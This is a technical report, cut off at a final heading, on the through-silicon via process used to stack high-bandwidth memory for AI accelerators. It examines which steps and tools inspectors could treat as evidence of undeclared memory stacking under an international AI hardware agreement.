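# The full through-silicon via process sequence as evidence of memory stacking

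## Stacked memory, through-silicon vias and the question for verification

Manufacturers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory chips on a base chip and placing the stack beside a processor. Copper conductors called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run vertically through the silicon and carry power and data between the layers. The leading AI processors all use HBM, and three companies make nearly all of it. If governments agreed to limit AI hardware, they would want to know whether anyone was stacking memory without declaring it, and their inspectors could look for the machines that make TSVs, among other things. But makers of camera sensors, motion sensors and radio chips buy many of the same machines.

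### Why AI processors need stacked memory

The chips in the stack are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard working memory of computers, which stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. In an ordinary server, the DRAM sits on separate modules and connects to the processor through a fairly narrow set of wires on the circuit board.

That arrangement supplies data too slowly for an AI accelerator, a processor specialised for neural-network arithmetic. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the accelerator must read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory again. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give the bandwidth of a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, as about 1,638 gigabytes per second, against 51 for a standard DDR5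 server module. The whole difference comes from the number of data wires, 2,048 in the stack and 64 in the module, because each wire carries 6.4 gigabits per second in both.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Nvidia's Rubin processor has eight HBM stacks, which at the HBM4 speed above can deliver all the weights in about a hundredth of a second. A single user could therefore get at most about 94 tokens a second, compared with about three from eight DDR5 modules. Serving many users from one reading of the weights helps, but the model must also keep a separate record of each user's conversation and reread it for every token. Patel and Singh note that this rereading stays limited by memory however many users share the machine.

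Cerebras and Groq tried to do without HBM by filling their chips with SRAM, a faster but much bulkier memory that sits on the processor itself. Language models soon outgrew the SRAM, as Ma and Patterson recount, and both companies had to add external DRAM. Every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, now uses HBM, which makes up about half of an AI chip's production cost, according to Grunewald and Akula's *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). When the US government restricted exports of HBM in December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justified the restriction by citing the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need.

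### How a stack goes together

The base chip sits at the bottom and handles traffic between the memory and the processor. The core chips, which are the DRAM itself, are stacked above it. There are usually eight or twelve of them, and sixteen in the tallest versions. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts the thickness of each core chip at roughly 30 to 50 micrometres, about half that of a sheet of paper or less. Tiny solder bumps join each chip to its neighbour.

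Every chip in the stack needs TSVs except the top one, which has no chip above it to supply. An eight-high stack has a base chip and seven core chips with TSVs, plus a top chip without them. The top chip is also thicker than the rest, and TechInsights' *Towering Memory* explains that it evens out small differences in height and leaves a flat surface for later packaging. Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Samples 24GB HBM3 Modules* reports 60,000 or more TSVs in a twelve-layer stack.

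The vias also take up room. SK Hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of its ordinary DDR4 chips. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) attributes the difference to the area the vias need. A core chip therefore has its own design, with space reserved for vias from the start. The finished stack sits next to the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring and its own TSVs, because an ordinary circuit board cannot fit a thousand or more wires into the small space between them.

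A via's aspect ratio is its depth divided by its width. Narrow, deep holes take longer to etch and are harder to coat and fill. An engineer at the toolmaker Lam Research says in Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For Through-Silicon Vias* that the ratio for HBM has stayed near 10:1. At that ratio, a via 50 micrometres deep would be about 5 micrometres wide. Image sensors use much larger vias, tens to hundreds of micrometres in size.

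The other is when in production the manufacturer makes the via. In via-first manufacture, this happens before any transistors are made. In via-middle manufacture, it happens after the transistors but before most of the wiring, and in via-last manufacture, after some or all of the wiring, often from the back of the wafer. Semiconductor Engineering places image sensors in the via-last group and interposers in the via-first group. The order affects where an inspector would find the via-making tools. Via-middle work is closely tied to the wafer fab because the wafer still needs most of its wiring after the vias are filled, while a separate packaging plant can do via-last work on finished wafers.

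### The six steps

A usable via takes six linked steps, known together here as the TSV module:

1. Deep etch: a plasma etcher cuts a narrow hole into the silicon and stops partway through the wafer.
2. Liner: a deposition tool coats the wall of the hole with an insulator, usually silicon oxide, which separates the metal from the silicon.
3. Barrier and seed: further deposition adds a thin metal film that stops copper from diffusing, and over it a thin copper film on which plating can start.
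4. Copper plating: an electroplating bath fills the hole with copper.
5. Polishing: chemical-mechanical polishing (CMP), which combines chemical attack with abrasion, removes the surplus copper and leaves the surface flat.
6. Reveal: grinding and etching thin the wafer from the back until the buried ends of the vias can be contacted.

Accounts differ on where the sequence ends. Semiconductor Engineering lists five steps, ending with polishing. At that point the copper sits in a blind hole and does not connect to the other side of the wafer. Process descriptions in the research literature continue past polishing. *Fabrication and Electrical Characterization of High Aspect Ratio Through-Silicon Vias* describes mounting the wafer face down on a glass support and thinning it until the copper pillars are exposed. This sixth step belongs among those used as evidence of stacking, because chips in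 the middle of a stack need contacts on both faces.

The TSV module interests inspectors because it is a large part of what separates a plant that makes core chips for accelerators from one that makes memory for laptops. The two plants can have most of their equipment in common. Patel and colleagues write that when a manufacturer converts ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM, the main change on the wafer side is the addition of tools for forming and revealing TSVs, along with more capacity for solder bumps, because HBM wafers carry bumps on both faces. The industry quotes HBM capacity in terms of TSV capacity.

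### Who makes HBM now

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) divides the market among three firms: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Share of HBM market | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% |

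The order at the top may since have changed. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). These figures are rough because Bernstein derived them from South Korean export statistics by region. Either way, the same three firms lead, with 97% of production in early 2026, measured by wafers, according to Grunewald and Akula.

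The most likely fourth producer is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker. It took 10% of all DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier, but does not appear in Counterpoint Research's HBM ranking. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, within two months, as relayed in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, against around 70% at SK Hynix. Grunewald and Akula guessed in February that Chinese firms would make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 Nvidia H100-class accelerators. That now looks much too high, since no Chinese maker had reached volume production by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

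Downing adds that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming a source. In 2025, Patel and colleagues identified a supply chain for Huawei's HBM in which the Wuhan chipmaker XMC produced the wafers and a separate company, SJSemi, packaged them, at that time only on a research scale. It is not publicly known whether that chain supplies the stacks Huawei ships now.

### Why a treaty would look for undeclared stacking

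Hidden data centres are hard to find, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips instead. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that the search for hidden computing capacity is the first part of an agreement to fail as the capacity needed for a violation shrinks. Production is easier to monitor because, in their analysis, there are few enough chip fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and lithography suppliers to watch or, in the worst case, shut down.

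All of this assumes that the monitors know every producer. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, and that seems right for a whole fab built in secret. But a known DRAM plant could quietly install a TSV module without a secret building, and most of its equipment would already have an innocent explanation. A violator would still need processors to pair with the undeclared stacks, so this would be only one of several evasions required, though it would occur at one of the narrowest points in the supply chain.

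### What finding the module could establish

If inspectors find all six steps at a site that has declared no HBM production, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the finding is if the site stacks memory than if it does something else. Each tool has lawful uses. TSVs were first used in image sensors, and manufacturers also put them in radio-frequency devices, interposers and MEMS, which are microscopic mechanical devices in silicon such as accelerometers and microphones. A deep etcher alone is therefore very weak evidence of memory stacking. The full set of steps might be stronger evidence, depending on how few other production lines run all six.

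The answer also depends on what the evidence must prove. The most modest claim is that a line can make TSVs. Six working steps, in the right order and on the same wafers, nearly prove this on their own. Some doubt remains about quality, since a line built for wide, shallow vias may fail at an aspect ratio of 10:1.

The claim that a line can stack memory goes further than the claim that it can make vias. Stacking also requires DRAM wafers designed for vias, a base chip, machines that place one thin chip on another to within a few micrometres, and a way to test the result. In a presentation covered by ServeTheHome, SK Hynix names chip stacking as a challenge alongside TSV formation, bumping and thinning. Losses also compound as joints are added. In the simple model that Patel and colleagues use, the share of good stacks is the success rate of one joint raised to the power of the number of joints.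 At 99% per joint, 92% of stacks with eight joints work, and 89% of those with twelve. At 95%, the figures drop to 66% and 54%. Real stacks do worse than the model because slight misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over many. A company could therefore make vias well and still be years from selling memory stacks. It could also leave the stacking to a partner, as XMC reportedly did, in which case the plant that makes the vias would have no stacking equipment.

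Claims about intent are different because they concern the owner's plans. A firm may install a complete TSV module to make interposers, or to keep the option of entering the HBM business later, and during an inspection its tools would look much the same as those of a firm preparing to break a treaty. Purchase orders for DRAM wafers, chip designs, customer contracts and the flow of finished goods are far more direct evidence of intent than the equipment is.

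## From etched hole to polished copper

Five of the six steps take place on the front of the wafer. Any fab that makes ordinary copper wiring already deposits barrier metal, plates copper and polishes it, so an inspector would learn very little from an equipment list that only named those steps. Vias do require different machines, chemicals and process times, mainly because they are much deeper than anything in the wiring.

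A via 5 micrometres (µm) wide and 50 µm deep is a good example. Redolfi, Velenis and colleagues (2011), in *Implementation of an industry compliant, 5×50μm, via-middle TSV technology on 300mm wafers*, made vias of this size in wafers that already had transistors. Kumar (2012), in *Process Integration for 2.5D/3D*, a presentation for the toolmaker Applied Materials, reported that memory and logic makers were converging on roughly the same dimensions. Vartanian, Allen and colleagues (2014), in *Metrology needs for through-silicon via fabrication*, gave typical dimensions within a factor of about two of these. HBM vias have since become smaller and shallower, according to Semiconductor Engineering, but their proportions are much the same, so they present similar difficulties.

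The hole has a volume of π × 2.5² × 50, or about 980 µm³. Its wall has an area of about 785 µm², forty times that of the opening. Most problems in via-making arise because everything that coats or fills the hole has to enter through that opening.

### Etching a deep, narrow hole

A deep reactive-ion etcher makes the hole, using radio-frequency power to break gases into ions and reactive fragments. Sulphur hexafluoride supplies fluorine, which turns silicon into a gas that the pumps remove. Fluorine alone would etch sideways as well as downwards and leave a bowl-shaped hole. Via makers therefore use the Bosch process, which alternates etching with protection. After a few seconds of fluorine, the etcher switches to octafluorocyclobutane, which coats the inside of the hole with a thin fluorocarbon film. A voltage on the wafer then pulls ions straight down. The ions remove the film from the bottom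 of the hole but leave most of it on the wall, so the next burst of fluorine deepens the hole without widening it much.

Shen and Chen (2017), in *Three-Dimensional Integrated Circuit (3D IC) Key Technology*, give typical etch rates of 5 to 10 µm a minute. At 7 µm a minute, the via in the worked example takes about 7 minutes. The photoresist mask that defines the holes also wears away, but silicon etches 50 to 100 times as fast, so etching a hole 50 µm deep removes 0.5 to 1 µm of resist.

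Each burst of fluorine also etches slightly into the wall, leaving a stack of shallow ridges, or scallops. Chip Scale Review (2023) shows scallops of less than 40 nanometres (nm) in a hole 10 µm wide and 45 µm deep. The metal film that must later cover the ridges can be thinner than the ridges are high, so scallops this small can matter even though they are under 1% of the width of the via in the worked example.

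Etching slows down as the hole gets deeper. Choi (2015) found that narrower openings etched more slowly and ended up shallower, and suspected this was mainly because the walls block ions arriving at an angle. *Optimization Method for the Synergistic Control of DRIE Process Parameters* (2025) reports a test on trenches 5 µm wide. The first 100 cycles reached 77 µm, or nearly 0.8 µm per cycle. The next 50 added only 19 µm, and another 30 added nothing, because fluorine was colliding with the walls on the way down and the waste gas was escaping too slowly.

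More power at the bottom and longer bursts of fluorine took the same trench to 114 µm. But the harder bombardment also made ions bounce off the floor and strip the film from the lower wall, leaving the trench a micrometre wider at one depth than at another. A rebalanced recipe cut this difference to 0.28 µm in a trench 112 µm deep. Gas gets into a long trench more easily than into a round hole, so etching would stall sooner in a round via of the same width. Even so, a good etcher should easily reach 50 µm.

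Etching every hole on the wafer to the same depth is harder. The optimised recipe kept depth within about ±3% across a 100 mm wafer. For a 50 µm via, that is ±1.5 µm, and memory makers have to stay within that tolerance on wafers with nine times the area. The error does no harm until the manufacturer thins the wafer from the back, which exposes the shallower vias later than the deeper ones.

Shen and Chen also list defects that form during etching but are discovered only after plating: notches at the bottom corner, spikes of leftover silicon known as grass, and spongy patches in the wall. All of them shadow nearby surfaces, so the seed metal doesn't land there. The next step requires a smooth, clean wall with a slight taper and no overhanging lip at the mouth. An oxygen plasma and a wet wash therefore remove the leftover resist and film before any oxide goes on.

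### Lining it with oxide

Without a liner, the copper would leak current into the silicon and from one via to another. Heating the wafer in oxygen until the silicon grows its own oxide would make the most even liner, and Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this on test wafers in *The impact of sidewall copper grain condition on thermo-mechanical behaviors of TSVs*. But the process usually takes 900 °C or more, which finished transistors would not survive.

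Via-middle lines therefore deposit the oxide from gases, usually in a plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition chamber, at up to about 400 °C, according to Kumar. The limit is lower for via-last work, where the wafer is often already glued to a carrier. Willey, Srinivas and colleagues' 2010 paper from the toolmaker Novellus, *Enabling Robust Copper Fill of High Aspect Ratio Through Silicon Vias*, sets a ceiling of 180 °C to protect the glue. Redolfi and colleagues deposited the oxide by reacting ozone with TEOS, a silicon-bearing vapour. This reaction tends to coat deep features more evenly than a plain plasma process.

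The gases react fastest at the top of the hole, where they are most plentiful. In the 10 by 45 µm hole that Chip Scale Review describes, the oxide was 1.31 µm thick on the wafer surface and 0.85 µm at the bottom, or 65% as much. The worked via has more than twice that aspect ratio, so the same chamber would probably leave proportionally less oxide at the bottom. Purpose-built chambers coat more evenly. Kumar reported a 0.25 µm liner with essentially full coverage in vias 100 µm deep, although that is a supplier's figure for its own product.

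The thickness of the liner sets the electrical load of the via. Copper, oxide and silicon form a coaxial capacitor, whose capacitance is

C = 2πε₀εᵣL / ln(r₂/r₁)

where L is the depth, r₂ the radius of the hole, r₁ the radius of the copper inside the liner, ε₀ the permittivity of empty space and εᵣ the relative permittivity of the oxide, about 3.9. With a 0.2 µm liner, r₂ is 2.5 µm and r₁ is 2.3 µm, and C comes to about 130 femtofarads (fF). The chip has to charge and discharge that capacitor whenever a signal on the via changes. A liner half as thick would double the load to about 265 fF. One twice as thick would bring it down to about 62 fF but would narrow the hole from 4.6 µm to 4.2 µm before any metal went in. The formula treats the silicon as a perfect conductor, so real vias come out somewhat lower. The 0.2 µm figure itself is realistic: Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Study of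 the protrusion of through-silicon vias in dual annealing-CMP processes*, used it in vias 55 µm deep with an aspect ratio of about 8:1.

The usual failure is a thin spot low on the wall, where the oxide leaks or breaks down under voltage. Thin oxide on the floor of the hole matters less in via-middle work, because the manufacturer removes it when exposing the via from the back. In via-last work, an extra etch has to remove the floor oxide to reach the wiring underneath, without also stripping the oxide from the upper corner of the hole. According to Willey and colleagues, hydroxyl groups left in low-temperature oxide can also attack the barrier metal and shorten the life of the via.

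Shen and Chen recommend atomic layer deposition for holes narrower than 3 µm. It builds the film one molecular layer at a time, so the film's thickness hardly depends on depth. In a hole 3 µm wide and 50 µm deep, a nominal 100 nm oxide film measured 91 to 95 nm thick all the way around. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the method's low throughput has so far kept it from being widely used in volume production.

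### Barrier and seed: sputtering into a shaft

The barrier, made of tantalum, titanium or one of their nitrides, helps the copper stick and must stop it from diffusing through, even when later processing reaches about 400 °C. The seed carries the plating current down into the hole, so any gap in it is likely to leave a gap in the via.

Most production lines deposit both films by sputtering. Argon ions strike a metal plate and knock atoms loose, and the atoms fly in roughly straight lines until they hit something. Seen from the centre of the worked via's floor, the opening extends only about 3° to either side of vertical. If atoms arrived from every direction in the usual proportions, the floor would collect about 0.25% as much metal as the open surface. For a round hole only twice as deep as it is wide, the figure is about 6%. Toolmakers get more metal into the via by ionising the atoms and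 pulling them downwards with a voltage, but the supply still falls with depth. The wall is also hard to coat because atoms flying straight down miss it.

Xi and colleagues sputtered 360 nm of tantalum and tantalum nitride onto vias 12 µm wide and 110 µm deep, but in places the barrier was only about 5 nm thick. *Achieving High Aspect Ratio TSVs*, an older trade article in Semiconductor Digest, put the highest aspect ratio that could be filled reliably between 5:1 and 10:1 because of this thinning. Shen and Chen also describe coverage as poor beyond 10:1. HBM vias are therefore close to the limit of what sputtering can coat.

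Thickening the metal seed layer helps only up to a point. Hwang, Miao and Rao tested this on holes 1 µm wide and 7 µm deep in *Development of Metallization Process for Fine Pitch TSV*. A thin seed reached only 2.6 µm down. A thicker one got copper to the bottom but left bare patches on the wall between 3.5 and 6.8 µm down. As they added more metal, it built up around the mouth until it sealed the hole, which kept plating solution out while the wall still had gaps.

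Hwang and colleagues solved the seed coverage problem by changing the etch recipe, which gave the vias a slight taper and reduced the scallops from over 40 nm to under 30 nm. The seed then covered the wall without closing the opening. Their vias are much smaller than the one in the worked example and have a lower aspect ratio, but the same trade-off between coverage and a clear opening applies to both.

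Better sputtering hardware also reduces the seed thickness needed. In vias 6 µm wide and 60 µm deep, close to the worked example, Willey and colleagues needed 0.6 to 0.8 µm of seed from a conventional chamber to fill the vias without voids. Their own chamber, which used a denser stream of ions to spread copper along the wall, needed 0.2 µm. They were selling the chamber, but the comparison gives a sense of how much extra copper a standard tool deposits on deep vias, which then has to be removed. *Dielectric liner reliability in via-middle through silicon vias with 3 Micron diameter* makes the same point about all three films, which leave less material on the surface to polish off when they coat the hole more evenly.

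Chemical methods can replace sputtering in very narrow vias. Shen and Chen describe how the Belgian research centre imec used atomic layer deposition for the barrier and an alkaline plating bath for the seed in holes with an aspect ratio of 15:1. The seed was about 80% as thick at its thinnest point as at its thickest. They also describe barriers and seeds deposited entirely from solution, which they think still need reliability tests. It is therefore possible, at least in a laboratory, to make vias without the usual sputtering chamber.

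Seeded wafers cannot be stored for long before plating because the copper film oxidises in air. In vias 10 µm wide and 100 µm deep, voids began to appear near the top once the gap between seed deposition and plating reached ten days.

### Filling from the bottom up

In the plating tool, the wafer hangs in a bath of copper sulphate and sulphuric acid and acts as the negative electrode, so copper ions deposit on it as metal. If the bath contained nothing else, the via's mouth would close first and trap a pocket of liquid, ruining the via. This is because current concentrates around the mouth, while copper ions run short at the bottom, where fresh solution arrives only by slow diffusion.

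In the worked example, copper must rise 50 µm from the floor of the via before the copper on each wall grows 2.3 µm and the two sides meet. The floor therefore has to grow more than twenty times as fast as the walls. The margin was tighter for Hwang and colleagues, whose seeded holes had openings only 300 nm wide, so the copper on each wall could grow no more than 150 nm while the floor rose 7 µm.

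Three organic additives make copper plate faster at the bottom of the hole than at the wafer's surface. The suppressor, typically polyethylene glycol, is a large molecule that settles quickly on copper and slows plating. It diffuses slowly, so it stays mostly near the wafer's surface. The accelerator is a small sulphur compound that travels down the hole and displaces the suppressor there. The leveller, often a dye, gathers around the rim and deactivates the accelerator, which keeps the mouth open and flattens the bump that otherwise forms over a full via.

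The name "accelerator" is slightly misleading, because the additive can slow plating a little when used alone. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigations of the electrochemical performance and filling effects of additives*, injected commercial additives into a bath one at a time and measured the current on a rotating metal disc. At one voltage, the suppressor cut the current by 82%, the leveller by 46%, and the accelerator by 15%. When the accelerator was added to a bath that already held suppressor, it took the suppressor's place on the metal and brought the current back up to 57% of the original level. At a different voltage, a small dose of suppressor cut the current by 71%, and adding leveller raised the cut to nearly 98%, apparently by plugging the gaps between suppressor molecules. These tests help explain the chemistry, but they don't reproduce how a hole fills, because a flat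 disc has no bottom or mouth.

In *Extreme Bottom-up filling of Through-Silicon-Vias by Damascene Processing*, Moffat and Josell of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) filled ring-shaped vias using only chloride and a suppressor as additives. Copper ions reach the bottom of the hole more readily than the bulky suppressor does. Once copper starts to deposit there, it breaks up the suppressor film, which speeds the deposition and breaks up more of the film. Nearly all the growth then happens on the floor, which rises as a flat front. *Superconformal Copper Deposition in Through Silicon Vias by Suppression-Breakdown* (Josell and Moffat, 2018) reports that in a dilute bath the fast growth starts partway down the wall, and that adding suppressor moves the starting point towards the floor. An inspector therefore could not rule out a bath for filling vias just because it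 contained no accelerator.

Operators control the current as well as the chemistry. Some reverse it for short periods, which stops the mouth of the via from closing too early. Others start with a low current and raise it in steps. Hwang and colleagues still got pinched-off vias at constant current after they had corrected the seed layer. Raising the current in steps gave them solid copper.

Voids are the main defect. They form either when the mouth of the via closes too early or when part of the wall has no seed layer, and they raise the via's resistance and can break the connection. Hwang and colleagues note that a via with a void looks much the same from above as a sound one. X-rays could not resolve the defects in holes as small as theirs, so they had to cut the vias open with an ion beam, though X-ray inspection works on wider vias.

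Filling the vias with copper is slow. Shen and Chen reproduce images of vias 56 µm deep that were full after 20 minutes, and Willey and colleagues report tens of minutes for depths of 60 to 100 µm. The worked via would probably take 20 to 30 minutes to fill, three or four times as long as the etch. *Through-Silicon via Device Non-Destructive Defect Evaluation Using Ultra-High-Resolution Acoustic Microscopy System* ranks filling as the longest and most expensive part of the process. Filling also uses a lot of copper. In dense arrays with vias 10 µm apart, like those Redolfi and colleagues made, the copper in the holes would form a layer about 8 µm thick if spread over the surface.

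### Annealing and polishing

When the hole is full, copper also covers the rest of the wafer. The thickness of this overburden depends on the bath and the size of the via. It was 0.81 µm for Hwang and colleagues' tiny holes, and 2 to 3 µm for vias 10 µm wide and 100 µm deep in Hwang and Kalaiselvan's *Development of TSV electroplating process for via-last technology*. A thick layer can bend the wafer, making it polish unevenly. Extra copper also adds cost because it takes longer to polish and uses more slurry and pads. For this reason, Sandia's *Automated Endpoint Detection of Copper Electrodeposition in TSVs* (2022) describes a way to detect when the vias are full.

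Before polishing, the manufacturer heats the wafer. By Liu and colleagues' figures, copper expands by 16.7 parts per million per degree and silicon by only 2.6. Between room temperature and 400 °C, a free copper rod 50 µm long would grow about 0.26 µm more than the silicon around it. Later wiring steps reach such temperatures, and the copper can then push up into the fine wiring above. It does not sink back fully when it cools, because it has deformed permanently. Shen and Chen show vias of exactly the size used in the worked example, in which the copper began to protrude after half an hour at 350 °C and bulged after half an hour at 450 °C. In Xi and colleagues' larger vias, the copper formed mushroom-shaped caps that had probably started to tear the metal away from the oxide.

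Annealing before polishing makes most of this movement happen while the copper is still free to rise, and polishing then removes the bump. In *Impact of post-plating anneal and through-silicon via dimensions on Cu pumping* (2013), De Messemaeker, Pedreira and colleagues at imec annealed vias in different ways, then heated them for 20 minutes at 420 °C to see how much further the copper would move. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013), the team inspected about 4,000 vias, some of them 5 by 50 µm. The copper moved less after hotter and longer anneals, and the best anneal was the same as the later heat treatment, 20 minutes at 420 °C. But vias on the same sample varied widely, and a good average was not enough because a chip with thousands of vias fails if its worst one does.

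Liu and colleagues annealed and polished their wafers twice. Average protrusion ranged from 7.6 nm after two one-hour anneals at 350 °C to 13.2 nm after 20-hour anneals at 250 °C. They measured it after the final polish, with nothing on top of the copper, so the result shows how flat a surface the method leaves. It doesn't show how far the vias would rise under several layers of wiring.

Polishing usually takes two stages. First, a rotating pad and a slurry that attacks copper remove the overburden, stopping at the barrier. A second slurry then removes the barrier, stopping at the insulator beneath. Too little polishing leaves copper that shorts the vias together, while too much hollows out their tops (dishing) or wears through the oxide to bare silicon. Kumar aimed to lose less than 10 nm of insulator while removing a copper layer at least a hundred times as thick.

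Hwang and Kalaiselvan tried to avoid the heavy polishing by plating a thin nickel layer on the seed and letting it oxidise in air for ten minutes. The copper overburden then stuck so weakly that adhesive tape pulled it off. However, the nickel stayed behind, and neither standard copper polishing nor simple chemistry removes it easily, so the method was not ready for production.

### What an ordinary copper line does differently

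Fabs make ordinary copper wiring by the damascene process. They etch trenches and small holes into an insulating layer, coat them with barrier and seed layers, plate them with copper and polish off the excess. The sequence for vias sounds almost the same but differs in scale. Willey and colleagues describe TSV metallisation as conventional damascene deposition applied to very deep features.

| | Ordinary copper wiring | Via 5 µm wide, 50 µm deep |
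|---|---|---|
| Material etched | Insulating layer | Silicon |
| Width | Tens to hundreds of nm | 5,000 nm |
| Separate oxide liner | None | About 0.2 µm |
| Time to fill with copper | Seconds or less | Roughly 20 to 30 minutes |
| Excess copper | Usually under 1 µm | About 1 to 3 µm |

The widths and fill times for wiring come from DuPont, which sells plating chemicals. The table's rows on silicon and the liner are the most useful to an inspector. A wiring trench already has insulating walls, so a line that makes only wiring doesn't need to etch 50 µm into silicon or coat a deep hole with oxide. Such a line does have oxide deposition chambers for other purposes, and an inspector needs some knowledge of the equipment to tell them apart from a liner chamber.

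Kumar's list of Applied Materials products shows that the same platforms can hold chambers for via processes or standard ones. The deposition platform for the 400 °C via liner also carried standard oxide and nitride chambers, and the sputtering platform could hold either a dedicated copper barrier-and-seed chamber or a standard titanium and copper one. The machines would look alike from a distance, so the chamber model numbers would be better evidence than the platform name. Kumar also encouraged interposer makers to use the same hardware for their vias and for the damascene wiring on top, so even the right chamber would not prove that a line was making vias.

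Plating baths for sub-micrometre wiring and for vias differ more in formulation than in basic ingredients. Both can contain copper sulphate, acid and the same three types of additive. Moffat, Liu and colleagues, also at NIST, attribute bottom-up filling in sub-micrometre wiring to accelerator becoming more concentrated as the curved bottom of a trench fills and its surface shrinks. A via 5 µm wide has a nearly flat floor and gains little from this effect, so it needs stronger contrast between floor and mouth from the suppressor and leveller. Willey and colleagues wrote that vias required a complete change of strategy in process and bath chemistry, and Hwang and Kalaiselvan also refer to new chemicals for TSVs. A sample from the bath, or the supplier's invoices, could therefore be more informative than the tank. Current plating equipment may not show that a plant makes vias. The Applied Materials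 system in An and Zhao (2026), *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, fills HBM vias less than 3 µm wide but also plates the microbumps that join the chips, and many packaging plants make microbumps without making any vias.

The number of plating cells would not distinguish via filling from advanced logic production either. At 25 minutes a wafer, one cell can fill the vias of at most 58 wafers a day, so a line handling 10,000 wafers a month would need at least six cells running continuously. But an advanced logic chip may have around 15 layers of copper wiring, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and at one or two minutes a layer, its wafers would also spend 15 to 30 minutes in plating. The tool logs would immediately distinguish the two, because each wafer gets one long plating run for vias but many short runs for logic wiring.

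Polishing is the weakest of the clues. An and Zhao write that packaging involves thicker films, longer polishing and tighter tolerances than work on the transistors and wiring, and this is true of vias with 2 or 3 µm of overburden. But plating engineers have spent years trying to eliminate the difference. Willey and colleagues wanted the overburden below 1 µm so that fabs could use their existing copper polishing. As a manufacturer gets better at filling vias, its polishing looks more like that of any other copper line.

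## Exposing the vias from the back of the wafer

After the front-side polish, each via connects to the chip's wiring at one end, but the other end is still buried. A standard wafer is 775 µm thick and the vias reach only about 50 µm into it, so more than 700 µm of silicon covers their tips. Without the reveal step, a chip from this wafer could not pass power or signals to a neighbour on its back, and it would be far too thick. According to Patel and colleagues, the industry's height limit for an entire HBM stack in 2025 was also 775 µm.

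### From buried tips to working contacts

The manufacturer mounts the wafer face down on a glass or silicon carrier, because it will soon be too thin to handle alone, and a grinder takes off most of the silicon. *A Dry Etch Approach To Reduce Roughness And Eliminate Visible Grind Marks*, by Mumford, Hopkins and Guy, gives typical thicknesses for each stage. These thicknesses imply vias about 45 µm deep, and the tip positions in the table are derived from them. Mumford and Hopkins work for SPTS, which sells etchers for exposing the vias.

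| Stage | Silicon left | Via tips, relative to the back surface |
|---|---|---|
| Before grinding | 750 µm | 705 µm below |
| After grinding | 57 µm | 12 µm below |
| After polishing | 55 µm | 10 µm below |
| After etching | 40 µm | 5 µm above |

Grinding leaves marks up to 400 nm deep and damages the silicon beneath them, so the manufacturer polishes the back next. On a memory wafer, the polishing stops short of the vias because it would otherwise smear copper from their tips across bare silicon.

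A plasma etcher removes the last 15 µm instead. It uses sulphur hexafluoride, as the hole etch does, but without the protective film, so it lowers the whole back surface at once. The plasma etches silicon about 100 times as fast as oxide, which leaves the tips standing above the surface with their liners on. By the time a tip is 5 µm tall, the oxide on top has lost about 0.05 µm. That is a quarter of a 0.2 µm liner, and a larger share if the liner is thinner at the bottom of the hole, which is now the tip. If the plasma breaks through the liner, it reacts with the copper and leaves compounds that cause defects later.

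A deposition tool then covers the back with silicon nitride and oxide. This passivation layer keeps copper away from the silicon and supports the via tips during the next polish. Kumar gives a deposition temperature of 180 °C; the glue on the carrier can't withstand much more. Polishing levels the tips and removes the film and liner from the top of each one, which exposes the copper while the silicon around it stays covered. In Rhoades (2013), *Overview of CMP for TSV Applications*, two wafers had tips 2.2 and 3.1 µm high before this polish and steps of 6 and 10 nm after it.

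Finally, the manufacturer forms metal pads or solder bumps on the exposed copper. HBM4 still uses small solder bumps. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper to copper and oxide to oxide without solder, is expected to arrive with HBM4E and HBM5, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). An inspector would then find no bumps on the back of the wafer, but the manufacturer would still have to expose the vias.

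Some production lines skip or replace parts of this sequence. The polish before etching can account for up to half the cost of the reveal, and it tends to chip or crack wafers with less than about 35 µm of silicon left. Mumford and colleagues replaced the polish with a smoothing etch in the same chamber as the reveal etch, and report that a manufacturer now uses this smoothing etch in production. In *Silicon Wafer Thinning to Reveal Cu TSV* (2012), Mauer, Taddei and colleagues replaced the plasma etch with potassium hydroxide solution, which also dissolves silicon while leaving the liner and copper intact.

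Interposers allow cruder methods. Rhoades describes polishing through about 30 µm of silicon and into the copper, which took half an hour. A passive interposer has no transistors that stray copper could harm, and an engineer at the grinder maker Disco told 3D InCites (2014), a trade publication, that a single grinding pass can expose all its vias.

### Why the etcher needs to find the tips

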